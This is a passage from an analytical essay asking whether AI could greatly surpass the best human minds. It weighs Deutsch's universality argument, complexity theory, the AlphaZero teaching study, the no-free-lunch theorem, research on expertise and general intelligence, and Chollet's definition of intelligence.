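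Takeoff would probably be slower too. If conventional chips can improve only about 200-fold, an AI that redesigned them could not achieve the half-million-fold gain that Yudkowsky's estimate implies. It would have to get the rest from better software, unconventional hardware that nobody yet knows how to mass-produce, or many more chips and power stations. All of these except software take years to build. How much software can still improve is a separate question, which Cannell calls the main crux of the dispute over fast takeoff.

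An efficiency limit does not determine how difficult a problem a machine can solve. The owner of a gigawatt data centre could use it to run a million AI workers of ordinary ability, or could devote all of it to one mathematical question for a year. Whether the second use would produce something no person could have found depends on how well the machine reasons and how much extra work helps with the problem, and operations per joule measures neither of these.

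## Are all general reasoners equivalent in principle?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks no AI could have an idea that people couldn't understand. An AI might think faster or remember more, but people could increase their own speed and memory. If he is right, a data centre might answer a mathematical question before any person did, but people could still come to understand the answer. His argument starts from a discovery about computers.

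### Computational universality

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless paper tape. He showed that one such machine can simulate any other. It reads a description of the other machine from its tape, looks up what that machine would do next, does it, and repeats. This ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, is called computational universality. Laptops have it, except that their memory is limited, and so does a person with a pencil and enough paper.

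Deutsch extended the idea from programs to physics. Quanta Magazine (2015) illustrates his reasoning with a person multiplying on an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator, two very different physical systems that obey the same laws. Deutsch's principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

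A universal machine can be very simple. In 1962 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, found one with only seven internal states and four symbols. Cannell remarks that nothing is more general than a Turing machine, which is true if "general" refers to the problems a machine can eventually solve. But by that measure Minsky's machine is as general as any brain or data centre.

### Deutsch's argument

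Deutsch gives his reasons in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* and in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In outline:

1. Brains are universal computers, so speed and memory are the only limits on what their hardware can do.
2. People can add speed and memory with tools, and could match any machine by using the same technology.
3. People can create any explanation that any mind can create.
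4. Therefore no mind is qualitatively beyond ours.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In the book, Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply that, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

Some people suspect that certain thoughts need special hardware, such as a brain circuit for love or mathematical insight. Deutsch told Patel that any such circuit would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out the same signals and chemical changes could do the same job for someone born without the circuit.

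### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, no brain or real computer is universal, because each has finite memory and Turing's machine has unlimited tape. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so some programs are too big for it. Deutsch accepts this but thinks it unimportant, since people can keep adding memory.

Paper and hard disks store information well, but they are a poor substitute for the memory people use to think. Even at 45 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's highest figure for reading, a person would need more than five years without sleep to take in a gigabyte of new information. A mind that held the gigabyte internally could compare any two parts of it immediately, while a reader would have to keep looking them up.

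Deutsch could answer that the extra memory should go inside the brain. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of his view, objects that this changes the claim, because an augmentation this radical would create a different kind of intelligence. Whether it would depends partly on how we define "a different kind of intelligence". But if people have to rebuild their brains to keep up with an AI, the AI may still be far more capable than anyone who hasn't.

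### More time solves more problems

Time limits what a computer can solve more than the phrase "given enough time" suggests. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that no program could solve without it. For example, for inputs of length n, there are problems that some program can solve within n³ steps but that no program can solve within n².

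The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the correct answer is the opposite of the one the program gives when run on its own text for n² steps, or "yes" if the program hasn't answered by then. For long texts, a computer can solve this problem within n³ steps. But if a program Q could solve it within n² steps, Q would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text, which is impossible.

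The theorem describes how the time needed grows with input length, so a mind ten times faster than ours wouldn't be in a higher class. The proof also uses an artificial problem. But the theorem does show that a cleverer method can't always make up for a lack of time.

A more practical example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Deutsch conceded to Patel that there are many such problems we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. The obvious method is to try every route. A better one, published in 1962, is to record only the shortest path through each group of cities for each city where the path could end. Longer paths with the same end can be discarded, because the rest of the journey is the same.

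For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 different routes, while the better method takes about 45 million steps. Suppose a person works nonstop at one step every ten seconds, and a computer does a billion steps a second:

| | 20 cities | 30 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Person trying every route | 390 billion years | 4 × 10^25 years |
| Computer trying every route | 39 years | 4 × 10^15 years |
| Person using the better method | 14 years | 35,000 years |
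| Computer using the better method | 0.04 seconds | under 2 minutes |

The person and the computer are both universal and would get the same answers with enough paper, but only the computer will ever finish the 30-city problem.

Deutsch's own field, quantum computing, has an even larger gap. Ordinary and quantum computers can solve the same problems if time and memory are unlimited. But the usual way to simulate a quantum computer with 300 quantum bits requires tracking 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

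Deutsch would tell the person to use the computer, which is a good but partial answer. People also don't need to follow all 109 billion steps for 30 cities to understand why the better method finds the shortest route. Understanding a method can take far less work than carrying it out, which is the best point in his favour.

The table also shows that a person using the better method finishes before a computer that tries every route, even though the computer is ten billion times faster. An AI that was better than people at finding methods could therefore have a much larger advantage than one that was only faster. People could borrow its methods if they could understand them, so Deutsch's case depends heavily on his claim that people can create and understand any explanation.

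### From computing to explaining

The theory of computation doesn't establish that all general reasoners are equivalent in principle. A universal computer can run any program, but only if it has the program. A child who follows simple written instructions can multiply matrices without knowing what a matrix is, and Minsky's seven-state machine can't produce a theory unless someone writes the right program on its tape.

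Deutsch agrees that the software matters. He told Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary intricate changes to its neurons. On his view, we differ from apes mainly in having a better program. This raises the question of whether a still better program could put an AI as far above us as we are above apes.

David Deutsch regards the ability to explain things as all or nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he compares it with number systems. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but ten digits can express any whole number if a digit's position determines its value. A small change produced a system with no upper limit, and Deutsch thinks something similar happened to human minds. He allows that there could be other levels of universality, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are not.

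His main reason is philosophical. If only superhuman minds could understand some truths, he argues, we could use those truths to explain anything, as people once used gods. He calls the idea "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He told Patel that nobody should accept a limit on understanding without an explanation of why it exists. For example, mathematicians have explained why no method can settle every mathematical question. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down and study its properties.

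This is good advice for scientists, who might otherwise give up too early, but it is much weaker as evidence about what minds can do. A limit on human understanding could exist even if we couldn't explain it, and Deutsch acknowledges that no experiment could prove his theory wrong.

Human understanding might also have limits that involve nothing supernatural. Some short mathematical statements have proofs, but only extremely long ones. A computer could check such a proof, and people could trust the result, but they might never understand why the statement was true. A mind that could hold much more at once might understand it. Deutsch can reply that people could expand their memories to match, but then he is again comparing the AI with rebuilt people.

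### Differences between people

If every healthy person can explain anything, the large differences in what people do explain must have a cause other than ability. Patel asked whether the 21 to 24 percent of Americans in the lowest group of a national literacy survey, who had trouble with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, could have invented quantum computing.

Deutsch answered that if the group is that large, the cause must be software (ideas, habits and interests), and that only brain damage or a similar defect would count as hardware. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. When Patel asked whether people who can't read well could learn about quantum computing, Deutsch said yes, although they might first have to learn much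 of the culture that science depends on.

Patel then raised studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, about what one would expect if the same person took the test twice. Deutsch replied that such studies can't control for everything. He suggested that twins might share some feature of their appearance that unconsciously affects how parents treat them at age three or four, and that this treatment might determine their IQ. Patel objected that no researcher has identified such a feature.

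Deutsch offered the suggestion only to show that the twin studies don't prove a difference in hardware. But the explanation is weak by his own standards, because an unknown feature that leads to unknown treatment could account for almost any result. Genes that affect how brains develop seem a more likely cause of much of the twins' similarity.

For a comparison with AI, the cause of the differences between people matters less than one might expect. If the cause is hardware, then working human brains already vary in what they can explain. If it is software, then one person can invent a quantum algorithm while another with a similar brain struggles with a deposit slip. In that case, an AI with better software than ours could be far ahead of us, and catching up might be at least as hard for us as it is for adults who have had trouble reading all their lives.

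Deutsch's argument also applies only to AIs that create explanations as people do. He told Patel that a program can learn to master chess from scratch, but that only a general intelligence could have thought of the smartphone. In a later reply to a test proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A machine that never chose its own motivations could still outperform people at many tasks, and his argument doesn't limit how many.

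### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn ideas that a machine found first. AlphaZero learned chess, as it learned Go, by playing against itself, and it plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from its neural network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

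For each chess position, the network's internal activity forms a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list, v. They measured how strongly the concept was present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives v·z. They then compared the moves AlphaZero planned with a worse sequence it had considered, and looked for a v that was mostly zeros and satisfied

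v·z (planned) ≥ v·z (worse)

at each step.

Many of the concepts found this way were already familiar to people or useful only in a single position, so Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

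Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
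| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of that pawn move, White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead, when the same sacrifice would otherwise have lost. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but this combination surprised them. One grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle on the same concept "not natural".

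The experiment supports Deutsch to some extent. The best human players seem to have learned something no human had taught them, from just a handful of a machine's examples. But Schut and colleagues describe the study as only a proof of concept. It had just four participants and no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves.

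The selection of concepts matters more for the question of equivalence, because the researchers deliberately chose teachable ones. The results therefore can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles. Part of AlphaZero's strength also comes from the number of positions it examines, which nobody can teach as a concept. So people can learn some superhuman ideas without playing at a superhuman level.

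### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another argument for rough equivalence is that every gain in one kind of thinking requires a loss in another. Its mathematical basis is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided that no method tests the same candidate solution twice.

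An example with three boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. The first box a searcher opens contains a prize in four of them, whichever box it is. Opening two boxes turns up at least one prize in six arrangements, and opening all three does so in seven. These counts are the same for any order and any rule for choosing the next box, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others.

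Kelly doubts that any one machine will do everything better because, he writes, "You can only have tradeoffs." The neuroscientist Erik Hoel connects this idea to the theorem. According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay that replies to both, Hoel compares mental abilities to linked sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others. He cites savants, who have one extraordinary ability but struggle with much else. If humans already have a good balance, a general AI couldn't be much better overall, and a specialised program could beat it at any particular task.

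The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but almost none of them resemble anything in the real world. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 objects "yes" or "no". Only about two billion computer programs are 30 bits long or shorter, so at most one labelling in 10^20 follows a rule that simple. Nearly all the others have no useful pattern, so the best anyone can do is guess. The real world is full of patterns, such as objects that keep their shape and causes that keep having the same effects. A method that exploits these patterns can do better on every problem we care about and do worse only on problems that never arise.

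The theorem also implies that, averaged over all possible problems, a physicist predicts no better than a squirrel or a coin flip. Physicists are still much better than squirrels at physics, so the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that is much better at physics than physicists are.

Trade-offs between real skills are more serious, but the essay gives several reasons to doubt that they keep AI near our level. Mental abilities are positively correlated among most people, which is the opposite of what Hoel's sliders predict. Human brains also have to keep a body alive and manage a complicated social life, so a machine could give up many abilities that are useless for science or engineering. Where two ways of thinking interfere, a machine might switch between them as needed. Hoel is right that a specialised program will often win at its own task, but a general AI can use specialised programs too.

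### What a larger brain might grasp

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram explains that his Principle of Computational Equivalence doesn't settle what larger minds could do, though it might seem to put him on Deutsch's side. The principle is about computation in general, whereas brains do the narrower job of turning a great deal of information from the senses into a few decisions.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if any brain, however large, generally has to work it out step by step. But every such process also has what he calls pockets of reducibility, regularities that make it possible to skip ahead. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse without working out the moon's position for every second until then. Wolfram thinks of scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets, and he expects a bigger brain could keep more of them in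 mind.

He notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can easily contain millions of patterns that act like concepts, most of which have no name. A bigger brain might have words for far more things, keep track of more deeply nested phrases, and control more things at once. He writes that people can fly helicopters but could not fly quadcopters until computers took over most of the control.

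Abstraction is the possibility most relevant to Deutsch's argument, since mathematicians build each new concept on earlier ones. Wolfram suspects that some higher levels of abstraction require only education, while others may require a more capable brain. He also thinks larger minds could notice connections between distant fields that no one person knows well enough to link, and that this could be "beyond us" in a fundamental way.

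Some of what he says fits Deutsch's view better. In his experience, most advanced abstractions don't feel different in kind once he understands them, and the same patterns of reasoning work on them. He also expects that a larger mind could explain its ideas to us at least roughly, as one might to a five-year-old. But he thinks we might miss much of what it was doing, and compares us to a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

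Wolfram's claims are informed guesses, based mainly on comparisons with animals and neural networks and on his decades of designing a programming language. So far, nobody has found an important idea that a machine understands but people have failed to learn despite trying hard. Such a case would be difficult to recognise, because it would look much like a machine that gets the right answers for reasons nobody has worked out yet.

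## Do experts in different fields think in the same way?

Deutsch's argument is about what people could understand in principle. The strong form of the equivalence claim holds that the way experts actually think is isomorphic, or has the same structure, in every field.

Two simple games show how much this requires. In one, players take turns claiming a digit from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The other is noughts and crosses. If you write the digits in a grid with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three digits do. Claiming a digit is therefore the same as marking a square, and anyone who never loses at noughts and crosses can play the number game equally well by picturing the grid.

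Nobody has found a mapping like this between chess and surgery. The two are easier to match if we describe them vaguely, since chess masters and surgeons both assess a situation, think of an action and check it for danger. But a learner driver at a roundabout does the same, and a description that also fits learners can't explain what makes experts equivalent.

Someone who says that all experts think alike may mean only that experts in every field rely on the same mental mechanisms, that skill in one field carries over to others, or that anyone who reaches the top of one field could have reached the top of any other. Each of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

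### How chess masters remember positions

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it from memory. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

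So the master didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that his working memory was as small as anyone's, but he filled it with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player recalls as a unit.

They found the edges of the chunks by timing the players. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because they defended each other or stood on neighbouring squares. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one not much more often than by chance. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average and the beginner's 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three common kinds: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

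Chase and Simon had expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3. They suggest that the master may have linked chunks into larger structures, or filled gaps using his knowledge of how such positions usually look. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) corrected the result for random boards, finding that experts keep a slight advantage even there, apparently because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

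Three players is a tiny sample, but the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found the same pattern. He also found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but they don't consider more moves or look further ahead.

Experts in other fields also seem to remember this way. Experienced programmers recall working code better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the lines are in random order. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) say in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that experts generally recall much more of the relevant information after a brief look at a challenging situation. They also mention a student of average ability whose performance on a memory task improved more than tenfold after hundreds of hours of practice.

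Human experts therefore quite likely share this mechanism, but that gives little support to the equivalence claim, because beginners use chunks too. Chase and Simon recorded how often each kind of relation linked one chess piece to the next, and the master's frequencies had a correlation of 0.95 with the beginner's, where 1 would be a perfect match. If novices and masters share the mechanism, it can't be what puts the best humans on a separate level. Chunking also compensates for a small short-term memory, a limit that a machine need not have.

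### Does skill carry over?

A chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns of pieces, none of which would help with surgery. If expertise consists mostly of such patterns, we should expect it not to transfer to other fields.

Psychologists call it near transfer when training helps with closely related tasks, and far transfer when it helps with tasks that have little in common with the training. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined results from experiments in which children learned chess or music, or practised memory tasks, and then took tests of other abilities and school subjects. The training appeared to help. Children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

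The benefit nearly disappeared in better experiments, which gave the comparison group a different new activity. This matters because children may do better on a test just because they expect to, or because a new activity excites them. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations against groups that did nothing special, but only 0.03 against groups with another activity. For memory training, the effect fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study had such a comparison group, and it found an effect of 0.10. Near transfer remained substantial. Even against groups with another activity, memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

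Whether learning music improves other abilities is still disputed. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet. They say the meta-analysis left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but not for the comparison groups, which made music look less useful. In their own analysis, they found a significant benefit. But they accept that other kinds of training, including chess, video games and memory exercises, have not produced far transfer, and they leave open whether the benefit of music is large enough to matter.

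These experiments tested children who took lessons, not experts, so they don't directly show how much a grandmaster's skill would help in surgery. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, and that ability would help them in many fields. Sala and Gobet think they score higher because able people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, since teaching children chess doesn't seem to make them more able.

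Some knowledge does transfer between fields. A physicist who moves into economics can keep using calculus and statistics, because both fields need them. This agrees with an old theory that skill transfers to the extent that two fields share elements. But such transfer doesn't show that someone who has mastered one field already has everything that expertise consists of, and the evidence is strongly against that claim.

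Because expertise in one field seldom transfers to a distant one, a machine could surpass any single expert by learning several fields. A system that had learned the patterns of medicine, chemistry and statistics separately could solve problems that need all three, even if it were no better than the best specialist in each.

### What mental tests have in common

Even if skills don't transfer, top experts might all have the same underlying capacity and simply have applied it to different things. The main evidence for a common capacity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is

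score = λg + s,

where s is an ability specific to that test and λ, the loading, says how strongly the test depends on g. If scores and g have a standard deviation of 1, g accounts for a share λ² of the differences in scores, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 have a correlation of 0.49.

With a correlation of that size, most people who excel in one ability would not excel as much in the other. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 and follow the usual bell curve, and someone is three standard deviations above average in the first, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. The best guess is that this person is 1.5 standard deviations above average in the second, which is in the top 7 percent. The chance that they are also at least three standard deviations above average in the second is about 4 percent, 30 times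 the chance for a random person.

The link between scores on different tests also seems to weaken as ability rises. In 1927 Charles Spearman, who had proposed g, reported an average correlation of 0.47 between 12 tests in 78 ordinary children, and 0.78 in 22 children with intellectual disabilities. He reasoned that a shortage of general ability holds back everything a weak student does, while strong students have enough of it and differ mainly in specific abilities.

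Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, examined 408 studies from about a century of research and found that correlations between tests and loadings on g both fell as ability rose. The decline may be modest. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a preprint using scores from 42,207 German children and adolescents, estimates the effect of ability on loadings at −0.046, which is small compared with a loading of 0.7. So g still matters among very able people, but their strength in one area predicts their strength in others somewhat less well than it does for less able people.

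### Differences within the top 1 percent

If minds became equivalent above some level of ability, differences above that level should stop mattering. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth tests this among the top 1 percent. It began in the United States in the early 1970s and had more than 5,000 participants in five groups when Lubinski and Benbow (2006) reviewed it. Many of them took the maths part of the SAT, an exam for university applicants, by the age of 13. The exam is hard enough to separate very able children who would all get nearly full marks on an ordinary school test.

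Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 of these adolescents for more than 25 years. Those with higher early maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same level of degree, so access to a doctorate doesn't explain all of the difference. Robertson and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, used data on nearly 2,500 participants. In the lowest quarter of the top 1 percent, 15.4 percent earned doctorates, far more than in the general population, yet differences in ability within the top 1 percent still predicted achievement. Robertson and colleagues argue that studies which found a threshold often had too few people, or measures too crude, to detect differences at the top.

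The top 1 percent would include about 80 million people worldwide, and Park and colleagues (2007) note that IQs within it run from about 137 to over 200. A defender of equivalence could therefore put the threshold higher, at one person in a million, where there is much less evidence. Patents and doctorates also depend on interest and opportunity as well as ability. But the study is good evidence against a threshold at the top 1 percent, and it shows no sign of one just above that level.

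The study also found that people's strengths predict their fields. Robertson and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field they achieve it in. In one follow-up of people with exceptional early scores, summarised by the Fordham Institute, those strongest in maths tended to go into computing and engineering, and those strongest verbally into the social sciences.

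That could be a matter of preference. A person who is brilliant at maths and merely excellent at languages may choose engineering even though they could also have succeeded as a historian. In the same follow-up, 94 percent of participants were in the top 1 percent even on the weaker of their two scores. This is much closer to equal capacity than the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 suggests. However, the researchers found the participants through talent searches, which attract children who do well at school in general.

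Early ability also does not guarantee later achievement. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, followed 259 people who had IQs of about 160 or more as children. By the age of 40, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent held patents. These rates are very high, but most of the group had neither a doctorate nor a patent.

### How much practice explains

Test scores measure current ability, so someone who believes in equal capacity could attribute differences in scores to training. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that expert performance largely reflects the amount of deliberate practice, which is practice designed to improve performance. At the music academy they studied, the best violinists had practised for more than 10,000 hours by age 20, and the least accomplished group for about 4,600.

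Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies covering 11,135 participants. They measured how much of the variance in performance goes along with differences in practice. Variance is a measure of how widely people differ, and this share of it is the square of the correlation between practice and performance.

| Field | Correlation with practice | Share of variance explained |
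|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 0.05 | under 1% |

The overall share was 12 percent. Macnamara and colleagues published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and in 2019 Ericsson and Harwell gave the figure as 14 percent. The result for professions is weak evidence because it comes from only 321 people and it is hard to judge who is the better manager or teacher.

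Ericsson and Harwell reply that many of the 88 studies didn't measure deliberate practice at all. In the original sense, a teacher designs the exercises for one student, who gets immediate feedback and tries again. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, which also allow focused practice without a teacher, practice explained 29 percent of the variance. They then corrected for measurement error, because people remember their hours of practice badly and tests of performance are imperfect. The correction is

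corrected share = observed share / (reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure),

where a perfect measure has a reliability of 1. It raised the figure to 61 percent, so the two reliabilities must multiply to about 0.48.

A correction that more than doubles a result depends heavily on the estimate of error. In *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) say that practice still explains much less than half of the variance in their 2014 data across a wide range of assumptions about reliability. Those data also give another reason for doubt. If poor memory for past practice hides its effect, studies in which people kept a log should find a larger effect than studies that relied on interviews. Instead, practice explained 5 percent of the variance in the log studies and 20 percent in the interview studies. This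 comparison isn't conclusive, because the log studies may have looked at different fields.

Even 61 percent would leave a large part of the differences unexplained. Better teachers or an earlier start, rather than talent, may explain some of the rest. Talent may also account for part of the 61 percent, because people tend to give up activities they are bad at. The practice chess masters needed to reach that level ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

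The evidence makes it unlikely that top experts in different fields all have equal capacity. People at the top of one field would probably do well in most others, but there is no good reason to think that they could all reach the top of any field they chose. Even if they could, nobody has time to do it in every field. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes around 25,000 hours of practice. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than 12 years, so someone could practice that much about four times in a 50-year career.

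### A general factor in machines

Researchers have started to look for something like g in AI systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the method, which treats each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as a mental test. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities someone has. A model could therefore be good at many things without a general factor behind them.

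AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. That sum captures about half of the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight.

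That is about the same as in people. If n tests all have a correlation of r with one another, the first component captures a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For Spearman's 12 tests and ordinary children, with r = 0.47, this comes to 51 percent.

Only one other component in Epoch AI's analysis stood out from noise, and only barely. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that models become good at what their developers work on.

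Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models. One found a single general factor, and the other found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since a set of tests that leaves out some abilities can't reveal them.

A general factor also doesn't show that a single ability produces all the scores. Among children aged 4 to 14, height, vocabulary and running speed are correlated, but only because all three increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to have more computing power and more training data of every kind, so their scores in unrelated subjects would rise together even if nothing learned in one subject helped with another.

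Epoch AI describes two possibilities for AI models. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A better test would be to train a model heavily in one field and measure how much it improves in others, as Sala and Gobet did with children.

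A single scale of ability works less well for comparing people with machines. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places both on one scale but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. If expert-level thinking had the same structure in every mind, a problem that was easy for a capable person should also be easy for a machine that matched that person on other problems.

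## How much better than the best humans is possible?

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. If the best human minds were close to the limit of cognition, headroom would be small on almost every task that depends on thinking. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued for a similar view.

### Chollet's ball

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a 2026 post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet writes that improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. A ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. According to Towell, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already near the bound, and that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall by using tools.

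The ratio goes back to a definition that Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed for comparing people with machines. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The top of the fraction measures how far a task differs from what the system has met before, and the bottom counts the system's built-in knowledge and its later training. If two students pass the same exam, one after ten lessons and the other after a hundred, they have the same skill, but the first has the higher ratio. *chollet general intelligence test*, an online explanation of the formula, adds that if two systems start with the same knowledge, the one that solves a task that is harder to generalise to scores higher.

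Chollet chose this definition because skill alone is a poor guide to a machine's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program may play well only because its programmers did the learning. He writes that developers can "buy" any level of skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

Even if people learn almost as efficiently as possible, their skill may be far from any limit. If people learn at 80 percent of the best possible efficiency, a perfect learner would need a fifth less experience to reach the same skill, which is a modest gain. But a machine that learned exactly as efficiently as people do, with ten thousand times the experience, could be far more skilled than any person.

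We also don't know how close people are to the bound. Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^-n, so shorter explanations count for more, and predicts from the weighted mixture. No computer can carry this out, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Even the best learner anyone could build must therefore fall short of the ideal by an unknown amount, and nobody has measured how close people come to the ideal or to the best buildable learner.

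Towell accepts that people are close to perfect, partly because of their scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed by Chollet in which the solver has to work out a pattern from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Towell writes that people score about 85 percent and AI systems much less, but that is out of date for the original puzzles. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5 percent for that model. By Chollet's own reasoning, this doesn't prove that the model learns efficiently, because its developers may have produced the skill with large amounts of training. Still, as with language, people's old lead over machines was weak evidence of how close people are to perfect.

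A small improvement in accuracy per step can make a large difference to the result of a long task. Someone who gets each step of a calculation right 99 percent of the time has a 0.7 percent chance of completing 500 steps without an error. Raising accuracy to 99.9 percent per step, an improvement of less than one percentage point, increases that chance to 61 percent.

### Five hundred variables and a notebook

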